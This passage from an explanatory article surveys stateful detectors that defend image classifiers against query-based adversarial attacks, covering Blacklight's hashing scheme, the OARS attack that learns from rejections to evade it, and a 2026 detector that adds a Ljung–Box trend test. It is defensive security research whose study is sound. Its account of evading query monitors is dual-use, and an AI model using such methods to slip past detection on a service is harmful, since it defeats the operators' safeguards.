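The first two attacks raised an alarm about every 51 queries, which is as fast as the detector can react, since it needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison. The attacks still succeeded, but the attacker needed hundreds or thousands of accounts. In the third attack, a network altered each query so that it looked different but usually kept its label, which cut the number of accounts to about 97.

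An attacker could instead keep one account and push old queries out of the detector's store by sending unrelated pictures. Chen and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $1,500 per adversarial example, compared with $20 without the detector, if the store held 10,000 queries and the price was $1.50 per thousand queries.

Stateful detection can't catch an attacker who makes the adversarial example elsewhere and sends only the finished picture. Chen and colleagues suggested combining stateful detection with adversarial training on transferred examples. This cut the success rate of one untargeted transfer attack from 59.1 to 16.4 per cent. But it also raised the classifier's error rate on natural pictures from 7.8 to 14.6 per cent, so the test set attack, which relies on those errors, would work almost twice as often.

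The same kind of monitoring may help protect the model's parameters. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes stateful defences against model stealing, in which the attacker also sends many similar queries to train a copy of the model.

Banning accounts achieves little if attackers can easily open new ones. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with recent ones from all users and rejects it if it is too similar. To do this quickly, Blacklight rounds the pixel values coarsely, computes a code (a hash) for each short run of values, and keeps a selection of the codes as the picture's fingerprint. With rounding steps of 50 levels, a change of one level moves a value into another step about one time in fifty. About two-thirds of the codes for runs of 20 values therefore stay the same, and Blacklight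 rejects a query if more than half match. Blacklight usually detected an attack within two to six queries, and no attack succeeded when Blacklight rejected every query it detected.

### Learning from rejections

A rejection also gives the attacker information, because it reveals that two pictures were too similar. Chen and colleagues had considered this leak and thought it too slow to be useful, since the attacker would lose an account for each answer. Blacklight doesn't ban accounts, so the attacker uses only one query per answer.

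In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) exploited the leak with a method called OARS. The attacker first uses rejections to estimate how different two queries must be to avoid rejection, then runs an ordinary query attack with that spacing and replaces any query that the service still rejects. Wider spacing makes the gradient estimate coarser, but it is often still accurate enough to guide the attack.

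OARS raised the success rate of one gradient-estimation attack against Blacklight from zero to 99 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 100 per cent on ImageNet. The attack needed an average of 1,540 queries on CIFAR-10 and 10,551 on ImageNet. The best attacks reached nearly 100 per cent against all four stateful defences that Feng and colleagues tested, including the one by Chen and colleagues. The extra queries would have cost between $1 and $18. Other attacks did less well, and two of them succeeded against Blacklight on only half of the ImageNet images.

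A defender can respond by counting less similar pictures as matches, but then more harmless users trigger alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both the false alarms and the weakness against adaptive attacks to comparing queries one pair at a time.

### Adding a test for trends

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026), Lee, Fang and Chang tried to reduce the false alarms by adding a second test. Their detector first collects similar queries, using coarser rounding than Blacklight and a secret random number that makes the matching harder to predict. It then tracks the classifier's probability for one class from query to query. In an attack, this probability should drift because each query builds on earlier answers. Lee and colleagues expect no such trend in harmless pictures that look alike, such as frames from a security camera.

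They use the Ljung–Box test, which computes

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ rₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of queries, and rₖ is the correlation between probabilities that are k queries apart. Suppose the detector checks only neighbouring queries in a run of 15. A correlation of 0.6 gives Q = 6.6, which would happen by chance about 1 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.3 gives Q = 1.6, which would happen about 20 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues raise an alarm when the chance is below 2.5 per cent.

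The table gives averages over five attacks. The researchers hid attack queries among ordinary pictures and camera frames.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, true positives | CIFAR-10, false positives | ImageNet, true positives | ImageNet, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, usual settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

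This is a clear improvement on Blacklight. The false positive rate on ImageNet averaged 6 per cent, which the paper's abstract gives as the highest rate, but the rate for one attack was 9 per cent. The test contained far more camera frames than most services would receive. These frames were in random order, which would remove any natural trend. In a separate test with successive frames, however, the detector raised no alarms on 100 harmless camera sequences.

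The evidence about adaptive attacks is less convincing. Lee and colleagues ran two OARS attacks against the first stage of their detector, using 20 images from each dataset, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. Elsewhere, they write that OARS does produce adversarial examples, but only with so much noise that the attack loses its purpose. Perhaps they did not count these as successes.

Lee and colleagues' two attacks also never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, although Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82 and 98 per cent for the same attacks there, with a few thousand queries at most. The attacks in the 2026 test may therefore have been much weaker than the originals. If so, their failure against the new detector is weak evidence that it works. Lee and colleagues did not test the OARS version of the gradient-estimating attack, which had worked best against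 Blacklight, or an attacker who also disguises the trend in the probabilities.

The noise they measured is in the attacker's queries. On ImageNet, the attack needed random changes of up to 17.9 to avoid a match, compared with 8.1 for Blacklight. This noise makes gradient estimates less accurate and raises the number of queries needed, but an attacker can use noisy queries to find a direction and then make a final picture with much less noise. That picture would still have to differ enough from the earlier queries to get past the first stage.
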